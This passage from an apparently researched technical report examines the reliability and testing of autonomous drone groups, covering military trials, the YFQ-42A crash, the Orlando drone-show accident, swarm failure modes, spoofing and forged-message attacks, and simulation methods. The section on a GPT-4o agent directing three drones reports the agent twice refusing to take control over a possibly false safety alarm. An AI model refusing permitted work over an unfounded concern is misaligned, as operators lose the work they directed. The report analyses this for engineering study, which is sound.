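That demonstration came with a claim about speed. Honeywell and Shield AI said that Hivemind had cut the time to autonomous flight from an estimated 54 weeks to six. The dates in Terrill's report show what the six weeks cover:

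- In late April, Honeywell's engineers began training on Hivemind.
- By mid-June, they had flown one multirotor drone autonomously.
- On 8 July, in Minnesota, a single aircraft took off, followed a route, avoided a no-fly zone and returned.
- On 8 October, after three months of work on the detection model, two aircraft flew the mission near Phoenix.

The six weeks therefore ended with one drone's first autonomous flight, and the two-aircraft mission took more than five months. Comoglio's summary could mislead readers about this because it places the two-aircraft mission "after just six weeks" of training.

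The 54 weeks are an estimate, since Honeywell did not also build the system without Hivemind and time the work. A large saving is plausible, because Mitsubishi reported fitting Hivemind to its drone in under two months and Shield AI reported three months for an Airbus target drone. Honeywell saves time by starting with existing route planning and communication software, which lets its engineers work on their own detection model, but it also takes on any faults in that software. A fast first flight shows that the parts fit together but gives very little evidence of how long they will keep working.

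### Language models directing three drones

*Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, by Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan of the American software company Stottler Henke, reports one trial's failures in enough detail to count them. The trial used a large language model, a program trained on text to interpret and write ordinary sentences, to direct three drones. The US Air Force supported the project. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Newer models might follow instructions better, though some of the problems in the flights had little to do with the model.

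The system has a supervising agent and one agent for each of its three drones, Red, Yellow and Blue. Each agent is the language model with its own instructions, a list of functions it may use and the current state of the mission. If the operator types that Yellow should come home and Blue should take over its points 25 to 28, the supervising agent turns the sentence into two structured commands, one to return Yellow and one to transfer the points. Ordinary software then carries out the commands through ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. The language model therefore manages the mission and coordinates the drones, while ArduPilot controls their flight.

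Each drone had a safety pilot on the ground, who launched it by remote control and handed it over at altitude. The operator watched the mission and could type orders, and an independent team observed every flight. A flight counted as successful only if the agents took control when told to, the supervising agent divided the search correctly, every drone flew its assigned points, and the drones started their return without help from a pilot.

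In flight 1, the agents took control, divided the search and flew the route, but one drone did not start its return and a pilot had to override the software. In flight 2, the supervising agent did not take control after take-off and reported that safety conditions had not been met. The engineers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the same agent again did not take control in flight 3. They then revised its written instructions, and flight 4 went as planned. During that flight, the operator gave an unplanned order to bring one drone home early and pass its remaining points to another, and the agents did so.

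Ludwig and colleagues count flights 1 and 4 as successes, with one exception in flight 1. Under a strict reading of their fourth condition, only flight 4 passed. Counting each drone's flight separately, the software controlled six flights, and five ended without a pilot's help. None of these counts gives a useful failure rate, because there were so few flights and the engineers changed the software between them. Even if the four flights had been identical trials, the strict count of three failures would fit a true failure rate from about 25% to 99%.

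In flight 1, the drone was supposed to start its return once the autopilot recorded the last point as reached, but wind had pushed the drone wide of that point, so the autopilot did not record it. Both layers of software worked roughly as their designers intended, and the failure occurred because one depended on a signal that the other did not send. In flights 2 and 3, mission autonomy failed to start the task, but flight autonomy and the safety pilots kept the drones in the air. These failures made the system unreliable but not unsafe, since failing to take control is fairly harmless while a pilot still has it.

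The repair before flight 4 removed a false alarm if the altitude data were sound. If the data were wrong, the new instructions may have taught the agent to accept conditions it had been right to refuse. The paper suggests an altitude discrepancy only as a possibility, so the success of flight 4 does not show which happened.

The engineers' extensive simulations of similar missions had not revealed the problems. Manufacturers connected their drones to ArduPilot in slightly different, undocumented ways, and real sensors gave noisier data than simulated ones. In simulation, the agents had often solved problems that their instructions did not cover. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that language-model agents need fixed, rule-based safety checks around them and repeated field trials.

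### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. A review by the company and the Air Force traced the crash to an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*.

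An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity for take-off. A heavier aircraft has to go faster before its wings can lift it, and the centre of gravity affects how strongly moving the control surfaces raises or lowers the nose. With wrong figures, an autopilot can lift the nose too early or too far, or fail to bring it back down. General Atomics did not say which error caused the crash, or whether the miscalculation began with a faulty formula, a wrong fuel reading or an incorrect entry.

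*YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, notes that the failure was in flight autonomy, not in the mission autonomy from Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. The crash is therefore not evidence that either company's product is unreliable. It does show that mission autonomy depends on the flight autonomy beneath it, since tactical decisions are useless if the aircraft cannot climb away from the runway.

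The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, nearly eight months before the crash. Either the earlier flights had not triggered the fault or a later change had introduced it. The public statements do not give the number of earlier take-offs or describe the load that day, so outsiders cannot tell which is more likely.

### Accepting risk in testing to reduce it in service

Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, said that the response to the crash validated a policy of accepting "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". His argument depends on several steps.

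New flight software contains faults that reviews and simulations will miss, and some will appear only in flight. When such a fault appears in a test over the desert, with nobody on board and few aircraft built, the program loses an airframe and some weeks of work. In service, a fighter pilot may be depending on the drone, and the whole fleet may have the same fault. The Air Force should therefore fly early and accept some losses, because long delays for further analysis would postpone the drones' entry into service and could still miss the fault.

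Having two manufacturers means this policy delays the programme less. In the week that General Atomics stopped flying, an Air Force unit flew several sorties with Anduril's YFQ-44A, using ordinary airmen instead of engineers and test pilots. Helfrich cited this as evidence that the programme had continued to make progress.

The crash fits his argument fairly well. Nobody was hurt, investigators identified a cause, and flights resumed after about six weeks. The Air Force found the fault before it had ordered the aircraft in large numbers. A programme that never lost a test aircraft might be testing too cautiously.

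Still, the repair of one fault gives little information about the faults that nobody has found yet. As Littlewood and Strigini showed, those are usually rarer and take longer to find. The repair presumably made the YFQ-42A safer, but nobody can calculate from it how safe the aircraft is.

Helfrich's word "validates" is also stronger than the crash justifies. Careful and careless programmes alike would investigate the loss of an aircraft, change the software and resume flying. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how many new faults appeared per hour of flight, whether that rate was falling, and how many serious faults testing missed that later appeared in service. The Air Force's published remarks on the crash contain none of these figures.

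It is also unclear whether the team had to risk an aircraft to find this fault, a risk that makes most sense when simpler checks can't find the problem. Helfrich said that the team had "pushed the envelope", which usually means flying near the limits of what an aircraft can do. If the YFQ-42A was carrying an unusual load for that purpose, the information gained may have justified the loss. If it was making an ordinary take-off, engineers might have found the error on the ground by weighing the aircraft and comparing the result with the autopilot's figure.

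Helfrich's policy is a sensible way to look for faults, but it also depends on testing staying well ahead of service. The Air Force ordered production four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying, and the first formation flight of these drones came four months after that. Development flights can continue during production, and software is easier to change than a wing. But once squadrons are using the aircraft, any fault that testing has not yet found becomes an operational risk, which Helfrich wants to avoid.

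### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched about 500 small drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, for a show in front of a crowd. Many of them went out of control and fell, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery. The drones were Uvify IFOs weighing about a kilogram each, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB report into Orlando drone accident finds multiple errors*.

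Five minutes before the Lake Eola drone show, five drones had failed to accept their launch data. The crew restarted the fleet, which appeared to solve the problem, according to WDBO's *NTSB report reveals what led to Lake Eola drone show mishap*. The investigators' final report, published in September 2026, found a more serious error, which was that someone had entered the wrong centre point for the show in the software, as WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) reports. This moved the whole flight area 18 metres and brought it closer to the spectators.

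The pilot had also failed to update the geofence, the virtual boundary the drones must not cross, so the safety distance was shorter than the company's rules required. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) describes the last minute of flight of the drone that hit the boy. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly and began to descend after its systems detected an impact. It reached about 106 kilometres per hour, crossed the geofence and struck him at about 72 kilometres per hour.

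The pilot, who had worked on about 300 shows, let the performance continue after losing control of 43 drones, nearly 9% of the fleet. He told investigators that stepping in could have created more hazards. He also said that taking another five or ten minutes and going through his checklist once more might have changed the outcome.

The show was scripted, and the known errors were at the operator's station, where people prepare the show and set its limits. The flight software then followed instructions that put the drones in the wrong place. An 18-metre shift would explain why falling drones landed closer to the crowd. It does not by itself explain the loss of 43 drones, because their spacing would stay the same if every drone shifted by the same amount. Drones holding different versions of the show data could have collided, but it is unclear from FOX 35 Orlando's account whether they did.

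The pilot's 300 shows are a much longer record than any of the military trials provides, but correctly prepared shows give little information about what the fleet will do after someone enters the wrong centre point. Sky Elements accepted the findings and now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and an independent check of the show's settings. It has also locked the flight settings and enlarged the safety zones. The larger zones help even with faults nobody has foreseen, because they put more distance between a falling drone and the spectators.

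### What each trial supports

| Trial or accident | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Navy, two BQM-177As, 11 December 2025 | Software can direct two real jets in a shared defensive task | How often the task fails, or how the drones handle real opponents |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft formation, 26 October 2026 | Hivemind can fly several of these drones together, by the company's account | How many it can coordinate, on which models, and how reliably |
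| V-BAT and Hornets, Oklahoma, reported June 2026 | Different types of aircraft can share a radio relay and a changing plan | Whether the group keeps working under jamming or without its relay |
| Honeywell, two aircraft, 8 October 2026 | A scout can find a target and pass it to another aircraft | How often detection fails; the six weeks cover only the first flight of a single drone |
| Stottler Henke, three drones, four flights, undated | Language-model agents can divide a search and carry out an unplanned order | A dependable failure rate, or whether the last repair removed a false alarm or a valid check |
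| YFQ-42A crash, 6 April 2026 | Flight testing can expose a serious autopilot fault before service | How many faults remain, or how reliable the mission autonomy is |
| Orlando drone show, 21 December 2024 | Wrong settings and skipped checks can defeat a geofence and endanger a crowd | How a group that makes its own decisions in flight would behave |

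## How groups of drones fail together

A group of drones can fail even when every aircraft works as designed, because the aircraft may act on different information. A single fault can also disable all of them at once. Researchers have studied these failures mostly in simulation and sometimes with small drones in flight.

### Acting on old information

Suppose two aircraft, A and B, are patrolling at 40 metres per second when they lose their radio link for five seconds. B's software still holds A's last reported position, but A has flown 200 metres since then. B can predict where A is if A flew straight on, but if A turned, the prediction is wrong and B may plan a path through A's actual position.

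A late message can have the same effect. *Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022) studies drones that each plan a path, check it against the paths they have received, and broadcast it. In one flight, two drones broadcast new paths 10 milliseconds apart. Neither had received the other's path when it checked its own, so neither detected that the paths crossed.

The researchers then simulated ten drones swapping places across a circle, with 100 runs for each setting. EGO-Swarm, an existing planner, produced collisions in 64% of runs with no added delay and in 84% with 50 milliseconds of added delay. MADER, the team's earlier planner, produced collisions in 15% and 38% of runs under the same conditions.

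Their remedy is to make each drone broadcast its new path but keep flying the old one while it waits for messages about conflicting paths. If the wait is at least as long as the longest possible delay, the paths cannot conflict. The simulated drones had no collisions with this check, but their trips took longer, averaging 10.4 seconds with 100 milliseconds of added delay, compared with 6.3 seconds for MADER. The guarantee also depends on knowing the longest possible delay, which has no limit when a link is broken.

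Delay does not always cause collisions. In the SwarmNxt tests, six real drones repeatedly swapped positions for about two hours in total. Toumieh and colleagues recorded no collisions, although 0.2% of the data packets were lost. By the 3/T rule, which gives a 95% confidence limit, two hours without a collision rule out only rates above 1.5 collisions per hour.

### Two drones for one task, or none

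Many groups divide their tasks by auction. Each drone sends a bid, such as its distance from a target, and the closest one takes the task. If drone A bids 300 metres and drone B bids 250, B should go. But if B's bid never reaches A, both will go.

A lost message can also leave a target with no drone. Suppose drone A receives a better bid from drone B and gives up the target. A third drone then outbids B for an earlier stop on B's route. B's software also releases the later stops, including the target, because it based its bids for them on a route that included the earlier stop. If the release message does not reach A, A's software still lists B as the target's owner, and no drone flies there.

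In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested five allocation methods on four simulated robots with ten targets. When half the messages were lost, three of the methods produced a complete plan without duplicates in only 35, 18 and 5 of 100 attempts. The other two succeeded every time. One of them, DMCHBA, sends no bids. Each robot calculates the whole team's plan from the same starting data, so they all reach the same answer, but their data can start to differ once they move. In simulated missions with poor communication, robots using this method made an average of 1.7 visits to targets that a teammate had already reached.

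Two drones can be assigned to the same target even when no messages are lost. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones guarding a coast against an intruding aircraft, using real autopilot code. Each time the sensors reconfirmed the intruder, the software issued the mission again under a new number. The program that assigned drones treated every number as a new mission and sent the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the two drones took turns being nearest, until both were heading for the same point and collided. Each had only a narrow forward-looking distance sensor, which missed a drone coming from above, below or the side. The researchers fixed the fault by tracking assignments by target instead of mission number.

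A drone that crashes cannot announce that it has dropped its task. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, simulated drones that keep renewing their claims to places in a formation. If a drone stops renewing its claim, the claim fades and the place becomes free. After half the drones vanished without warning, the others restored the formation in 96% to 100% of runs at normal difficulty. The operator has to choose how fast claims fade. If they fade too slowly, gaps stay open longer, but if too quickly, a short radio loss can free a place that a working drone still holds.

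### A group cut in two

Suppose jamming splits six drones into two groups of three that can't exchange updates. Both groups will take over the same tasks if each assumes that the other has crashed, but a task may be left undone if each assumes that the other is still working. When the link returns, the two groups have conflicting plans. The software compares bids again, and a drone that has almost reached its target may lose the task to another with a slightly better bid.

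A drone that loses its link still has its own plan, but a group also loses the shared information that kept its members' plans compatible. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) warns that one broken link can cascade into a loss of communication across the whole network. The risk is greatest when many messages pass through one aircraft. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, recommends dedicated relays on high-flying, long-endurance aircraft, but notes that losing a relay can split the group.

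Liu and Zhang (2026), in *CC-OPI*, simulated such splits with drones delivering medicine and food across a field 10 kilometres square. The drones lost contact because their radio range was 250 metres, rather than because of jamming. Two standard methods, which fix the plan before departure, completed only about 58% to 62% of the tasks that drones could have reached in time. A third method completed up to 92% with full communication but only 17% to 38% with the limited radio range, because its rescheduling relies on every drone having the same information.

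The researchers' own method, which replans during flight, completed about 80%. Replanning alone was not enough. When ten drones ran a standard auction in flight, tasks changed owner a median of 660 times per run, compared with 19 for the new method. Part of the difference comes from how changes are counted, because the auction releases several tasks at once. The new method reduces changes by locking a task once a drone is serving it or is within 50 metres of it. It also makes drones less likely to take distant tasks, unless those tasks are urgent and no drone is handling them.

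The full method completed 19 percentage points more tasks than one of the fixed plans. A much simpler rule gained 12 of those points: each drone had its own territory before take-off and helped elsewhere only when a deadline was close. Fixed territories are therefore a sensible fallback for a group that expects to lose contact, although the group cannot then move work from a busy drone to an idle one.

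### Avoiding one collision and causing another

Suppose drones A and B are flying towards each other, with drone C just above A. A climbs to avoid B and enters C's path. C then turns away and enters the path of a fourth drone, D. Each drone has followed its avoidance rule correctly, but avoiding one collision has created the risk of another. In a dense group, a drone may have no free space to turn into.

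*SkySim* (2026) simulated two crowded situations, and neither produced such a chain. In one, ten drones received an order to fly to the same point. A rule that pushes drones apart when they come within 0.8 metres kept them from converging, though the spacing dipped briefly below that limit. In the other, the drones swapped places with those opposite them and arrived safely. A moving drone needs some distance to stop, so a rule meant to keep drones 0.8 metres apart has to start pushing before they get that close.

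Horaira prevents these chains by confining each drone to the region that is closer to it than to any neighbour, minus a safety margin. These regions do not overlap, so an avoidance manoeuvre cannot take a drone into another's region. In a dense jam, however, a region can shrink to nothing, and the guarantee no longer holds. Drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 simulated runs.

Emergency procedures can cause the same problem. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) propose that a drone return to base when it loses contact with the group. Jamming could therefore send every drone home at once on converging paths, while one operator received alarms from all of them. The design gives each drone its own return altitude, which someone has to assign before take-off because the drones cannot negotiate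 altitudes without a link.

### One faulty drone misleads the others

A drone with a false position can cause other drones to crash. It broadcasts that position, its neighbours move to keep the formation, and one may hit an obstacle. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) reports this result in simulation for a control algorithm that prioritised keeping formation over avoiding collisions. With a different algorithm, two of the other drones hit each other.

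False positions can also corrupt other drones' maps. The SwarmNxt software clears the space around each neighbour's reported position in a drone's map, so a drone that wrongly reported being beside a wall could make its neighbours delete part of that wall.

### Do numbers bring reliability?

A common argument for using many drones is that the others can carry on when some fail. This argument depends on the mission needing only some of the aircraft and on their failures being independent.

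Take ten aircraft that each have a 0.01 probability of failing during a mission. If the mission needs all ten, it fails about once in 10 attempts, much more often than a mission that needs only one aircraft. If it needs at least eight, it fails only when three or more aircraft fail. There are 120 ways to choose three aircraft out of ten, so the probability that exactly three fail is:

120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.000112.

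Adding the small chance of four or more failures brings the total to 0.000114, or about once in 9,000 attempts. For this to hold, the aircraft must also be interchangeable. If the others depend on one of the ten as their only radio relay, the mission will fail on average at least once in 100 attempts, however many spare aircraft there are.

If a tenth of each aircraft's failures are common-cause failures, which come from events that disable all ten aircraft at once, the 0.01 probability splits into 0.001 for a shared event and 0.009 for a separate failure. The chance that three or more aircraft fail separately is about 0.000083. Adding the 0.001 for a shared event gives about 0.00108, so the mission fails about once in 900 attempts, roughly ten times as often as before.

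This calculation is called the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the fraction of a unit's failures that it shares with all the others, and in this example β is 0.1. The table shows how the result depends on β.

| Share of failures that strike all ten aircraft (β) | Mission needs eight of ten: fails about once in | Mission needs five of ten: fails about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,000 | 5 billion |
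| 1% | 4,800 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 900 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

If aircraft fail independently, a mission that needs only five aircraft instead of eight is much more reliable. If β is 10%, needing fewer aircraft makes almost no difference, because spares can't help when one event disables every aircraft. Adding aircraft therefore improves reliability only up to a limit set by shared failures.

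The model is crude because it assumes that a shared event affects every aircraft. A real event may affect only some of them, as in Orlando, where the pilot lost control of 43 of about 500 drones. β is also hard to measure. In the example, a shared event occurs once in 1,000 group missions. By the 3/T rule, it would take about 3,000 group missions without a shared event to show that they are rarer than this. Flights by single aircraft add little evidence because they cannot show whether several aircraft would have failed together.

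Engineers can easily assume that failures are independent without justifying it. Giacomossi and colleagues take two navigation channels that each fail once per 10,000 hours and square that rate, concluding that both fail together about once per 100 million hours. If 10% of the failures were shared, both would fail together about once per 100,000 hours, 100 times more often than their target allows. To meet the target, the shared fraction (β) would have to be below 0.1%. Claiming a β that low would need strong evidence, because both channels run the same navigation program.

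### Why identical software fails together

Drones that run the same program can fail together because every copy has the same faults from the start. Their motors are unlikely to break at the same moment because each wears out at its own rate. Aircraft in one group fly in the same weather, receive the same orders and use the same satellites, so a condition that triggers a software fault in one may trigger it in all of them within seconds. Knight and Leveson found shared failures even among programs that different people had written.

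β stays below 100% even when all the aircraft run identical software, because a fault that depends on an aircraft's exact position or fuel level may affect only one of them. An error in handling the date or a message they all receive is much more likely to affect the whole group.

In an early version of Borghoff and colleagues' simulation, the safety program on each vehicle used a different clock from the sensors, so every sensor reading appeared out of date. The programs then blocked every command, and the whole fleet stopped although its sensors were working.

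### Attacks on a group and the defences against them

Interference with satellite navigation can affect every receiver in an area. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, while *spoofing* replaces them with false ones. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) simulated jamming by cutting off satellite positioning on three hovering drones at once. The drones measured their positions relative to one another and stayed together without colliding, but the group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres per second. Near a crowd, such a drift could carry the drones over people.

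Giacomossi and colleagues would instead have a drone land when its satellite position becomes too uncertain. That is a reasonable rule for one drone, but jamming could force the whole group to land, ending the mission even if every landing were safe.

**Authenticated messages.** An attacker might also send false messages to drones in the group. When Borghoff and colleagues inserted a forged mission into their simulation, the software accepted it and sent a drone towards a building, though a separate collision monitor stopped the drone each time. Authentication guards against forgery by adding a code to each message that only someone with a secret key can produce. This takes extra data and computing, and the operator has to distribute the keys and cancel those of any captured drone. Authentication confirms only who sent a message, so a genuine drone with a false position will still send an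 authenticated false report.

**Voting.** Drones can deal with such reports by comparing information and rejecting what most of them contradict. The hardest case is a faulty member that sends different information to different neighbours. A standard result in computing is that the group then needs more than three times as many members as faulty ones, unless members can prove what others sent them. Ten drones could therefore tolerate three faulty ones, with at least seven agreeing on each decision. The extra rounds of messages take time. If jamming split the ten into two groups of five, neither would have the seven needed to make a decision. Voting also fails when most members share the same fault, because they outvote the correct ones.

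**Dissimilar software.** Using different programs on different aircraft makes it less likely that one fault will disable them all. When General Atomics stopped flying the YFQ-42A after its crash, the Air Force could keep flying Anduril's YFQ-44A. But the benefit depends on how many aircraft a mission needs. Suppose five of ten aircraft run one program and five run another, and each program has its own shared failure once in 1,000 missions. If the mission needs eight aircraft, a shared failure in either program ends it, so it fails about once in 480 attempts, more often than with identical software. If the mission needs only five, it fails about once in 11,000 attempts, compared with once in 1,000 for identical software. These figures assume that the two programs share no faults, which Knight and Leveson's results make doubtful. The operator must also pay for and test two programs, and each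 gains only half the fleet's flight hours.

**Staged updates.** A compromised software update can put the same harmful code on every aircraft. If the attacker has broken into the supplier's systems, the update will carry a valid signature and authentication will not stop it. The operator can limit the damage by installing each update on a few aircraft first and keeping the old version ready to restore. Staging updates delays urgent repairs and leaves the group running two versions, which may divide tasks by different rules. It would also slow the overnight updates that Shield AI expects.

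A short trial of new software on a few aircraft will catch only frequent faults, and an attacker could write code that stays inactive until the whole fleet has installed it.

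## Testing autonomy in simulation and in flight

New software normally goes through several stages of testing before it reaches even a few aircraft. At each stage, engineers replace something simulated with something real. The tests become slower and more expensive, but they expose faults that the earlier stages could not.

### One new behaviour in six stages

Suppose five uncrewed jets guard a ship. Three fly at patrol stations and two wait in reserve. Engineers want to add a behaviour in which the nearest reserve jet takes over a station when the jet patrolling it runs low on fuel and goes home.

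The engineers start with a *pure simulation*, in which each jet is a point that moves at a set speed and turns at a set rate. A desktop computer can run thousands of departures in an hour. In some of them, the two reserve jets are equally far from the empty station and both fly to it, so the engineers give priority to the lower-numbered jet. A simulation this simple is good for finding errors of logic, but it can't reveal mistakes in the flight software because it doesn't run that software.

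*Software-in-the-loop* testing runs the real flight software on an ordinary computer, connected to a model of the aircraft. If the mission autonomy sends the new station's altitude in feet and the flight autonomy reads it as metres, the simulated jet climbs towards more than three times the right height, and engineers can see the error. Borghoff and colleagues found their mismatched clocks and their two colliding drones at this stage. But an ordinary computer may be much faster than the one on the aircraft, so these tests give little information about timing.

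For *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers put the aircraft's own computer on a bench and feed it artificial sensor signals. They can see whether it plans the route to the new station in time while also handling radar data and messages from four other jets. The test would expose a late calculation, like the 40.4-millisecond one in SwarmNxt, and, if it runs long enough, a program that slowly fills the memory. It does not reproduce the vibration, banking or freezing temperatures of flight.

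In a live-virtual-constructive test, one or two real jets fly with simulated companions. The reserve jet has to reach its station in real wind, and when it banks, its wing may block the antenna that receives the other jets' positions. In June 2025, Hivemind flew a real MQ-20 Avenger, a large uncrewed jet, alongside its *digital twin*, a computer model built to match a particular system. The flight added formation flying and patrol manoeuvres to the basic tasks covered by a flight that February, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Advances Combat-Ready Autonomy with Second MQ-20 Avenger Flight*.

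A simulated partner cannot hit the real jet or leave a wake, and it may report its position more accurately than a real aircraft would. The June flight, with only one real aircraft, therefore could not prove this kind of grouping "safe and scalable", although Shield AI claimed it had, according to Defence Blog's *AI takes control of Avenger drone in live tests*. Readers of headlines can also miss the difference between real and simulated aircraft. Defense Daily's *Scientific Systems Conducts Tests Of Autonomous Flight Software With Multiple Large UAS* describes a test with a single live MQ-20.

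A *surrogate* is a cheaper aircraft that stands in for the intended one. Shield AI (2025) presents the BQM-177A target drone as a way to work on autonomy when operational aircraft are unavailable or too expensive. Captain Todd Keith, a Navy programme manager, said in a NAVAIR (2025) announcement that a surrogate lets the Navy fly the software before anyone has built the intended aircraft. Flying several surrogates together lets engineers test real radio traffic and separation between aircraft. However, the results depend partly on the airframe. At the same bank angle, a jet flying 25% faster needs a turn 56% wider, so software that guides a reserve target drone accurately into position could make a faster fighter overshoot.

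Only the intended aircraft has the right weight, sensors and flight autonomy. The miscalculation that brought down the YFQ-42A was in that aircraft's own autopilot, so flights on surrogate aircraft would not have revealed it. Even these final tests cover only the weather, fuel states and opponents that the jets encounter on the days they fly.

Not every combination of software and aircraft reaches flight tests. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said that Hivemind must be able to fly both types of CCA in simulation, but that the Air Force had paired it with only one for flight tests because there was not enough time for both (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*). The magazine notes that Hivemind had already flown the MQ-20, on which General Atomics based the YFQ-42A. Those earlier flights make the simulation results for the YFQ-42A more believable, but the MQ-20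 has different autopilot settings.

### The gap between simulation and flight

A test is *valid* for a claim if its result would also hold in the conditions the claim is about. A test can be valid for one claim and not for another. The simulation with moving points can support the claim that only one reserve leaves for an empty station, as long as all messages arrive. It can't support a claim that the reserve gets there within two minutes, because it leaves out wind and engine response.

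The *simulation-reality gap* is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the world. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, lists friction, worn parts, badly calibrated sensors and people's movements among the things simulators model poorly. The gap can hide real failures and produce failures that would never happen in flight.

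Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and flight by flying the same manoeuvre in both. If the simulated jet overshoots its assigned position by 40 metres and the real one by 60, they can correct the model and try again. They can only make this comparison for conditions they have flown, and the rare and dangerous conditions where a simulator is most useful have the least flight data to check it against.

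The digital twin that Borghoff and colleagues built shows that a simulator can be more valid in some respects than in others. It models a stretch of coast 400 metres square, with two drones, one ground vehicle and an intruder that flies in from the sea at 6 metres per second. The twin represents a planned swarm, because nobody had yet built the physical one. The software receives radar, radio, sound and camera detections, and should send a drone only if the radar and radio readings agree, the camera confirms the intruder and a supervisor approves.

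For the main experiments, the researchers ran 11 configurations 20 times each, for 220 valid runs. They repeated four other attempts because of interruptions or faulty starts. When the intruder came from the front, the software sent a drone in all 20 runs. When it came from the rear or far to the east, the software sent none, because the fixed camera never detected the intruder. The software had followed its rules. The fault was in where the designers had placed the camera, and tests of only the frontal approach would not have revealed it.

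In another 60 runs, the researchers left one condition for sending a drone unmet. The radio reading conflicted with the radar, the camera's confirmation came too late, or the supervisor refused. The software sent no drone in any of these runs. The researchers point out that, with only 20 runs of each kind, the failure rate for each could still be as high as about 16%. The intruder also flew at the same speed along a fixed path, so this upper limit applies only to that scenario.

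The twin gives good evidence about the coordination rules, because the rules are software and the twin ran them. It gives reasonable evidence about how the vehicles move, because the real autopilot code flew them. It gives no evidence about how often a real camera would miss an intruder, because the program generated every detection from the intruder's true position. A script played the supervisor, so the twin also gives no evidence about how long a person would take to decide.

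Test equipment can also be faulty. The team first blamed an incomplete run and some very long delays on the timing of the camera's confirmations, but an audit of the recordings traced both to the scripts that ran the tests. The software now checks each run automatically before counting its result, for example by confirming that the intruder flew at the right speed.

### Searching for failures

Most simulated flights are uneventful, so running them at random is a slow way to find rare failures. Engineers search for them instead.

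In *scenario generation*, a program varies the conditions of a test, such as the wind, fuel levels and message delays. Evolutionary generators score each scenario by how close it came to a failure, keep the ones that came closest and change them slightly for the next round. *Fuzzing* sends software large numbers of random or deliberately distorted inputs. Chur and colleagues describe a fuzzer that alters the control settings of a robotic vehicle and watches for unstable motion.

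In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulated flight. At each moment it can add a gust, a sensor error or a lost message. It earns points when the flight ends in failure and loses points for unlikely disturbances, so over many flights it finds increasingly probable ways for the flight to fail. With the five jets, it might find that losing two seconds of messages just as the patrolling jet turns for home leaves the station empty, which is a fault worth repairing. Engineers would learn little from a hurricane that stops the reserve from reaching its station. Researchers have used the method on collision-avoidance software for airliners.

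All these searches need a way to recognise failures automatically, which is easy for a crash but hard for a poor choice of route. One method is to write down properties that must always hold, such as "no two jets come within 200 metres of each other", and have a program check them throughout every run.

Chur and colleagues counted the papers on each testing method. Of the papers they sorted by technique, 21 derived tests from a model of the expected behaviour, 16 used scenarios, 8 used fuzzing and 41 tested robots in the field. Only two derived tests from the internal structure of the code, and they found none on the basic practice of making sure that tests run every line. The counts measure published research, which may differ from what companies do. The main search also required the word "robot" in the title or abstract, so it probably missed papers that mention only drones or aircraft.

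**Importance sampling** is a way to estimate how often a rare failure happens. Engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then correct the estimate for the difference.

Suppose that on 1 mission in 1,000, a strong gust strikes while the reserve is joining its station. In the simulator, the reserve strays into a neighbour's airspace on one in five of those missions and never on the others, so the true failure rate is 1 in 5,000. If the engineers simulate 10,000 missions with gusts at that frequency, they will see two failures on average but could easily see none or four.

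Now they simulate a gust in half of the 10,000 missions. That gives 5,000 gusts and about 1,000 failures. Since gusts are 500 times as common in the simulation as in use, each of these failures counts as only 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a failure:

1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002, or 1 failure in 5,000 missions.

The typical error of this estimate is about 3%, compared with about 70% for the estimate from the ordinary runs. The engineers would need about 5.5 million ordinary missions to get the error down to 3%.

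The method works only if testers have correctly guessed which conditions are dangerous. Missions without a gust are half as common in the simulation as in use, so a single failure in calm air would count about twice, adding as much to the estimate as all 1,000 failures in gusts. The estimate also depends on the operational profile, here the assumed frequency of gusts. If the simulator models gusts badly, more runs will make the estimate more precise but still wrong.

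### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

In that example, 10% of the simulated missions failed, which is 500 times the true rate. The engineers could correct the figure because they knew how much more common they had made the gusts. Most evolutionary searches and fuzzers don't record such changes in frequency, so their results show that certain scenarios cause failures but not how often those scenarios would occur in practice.

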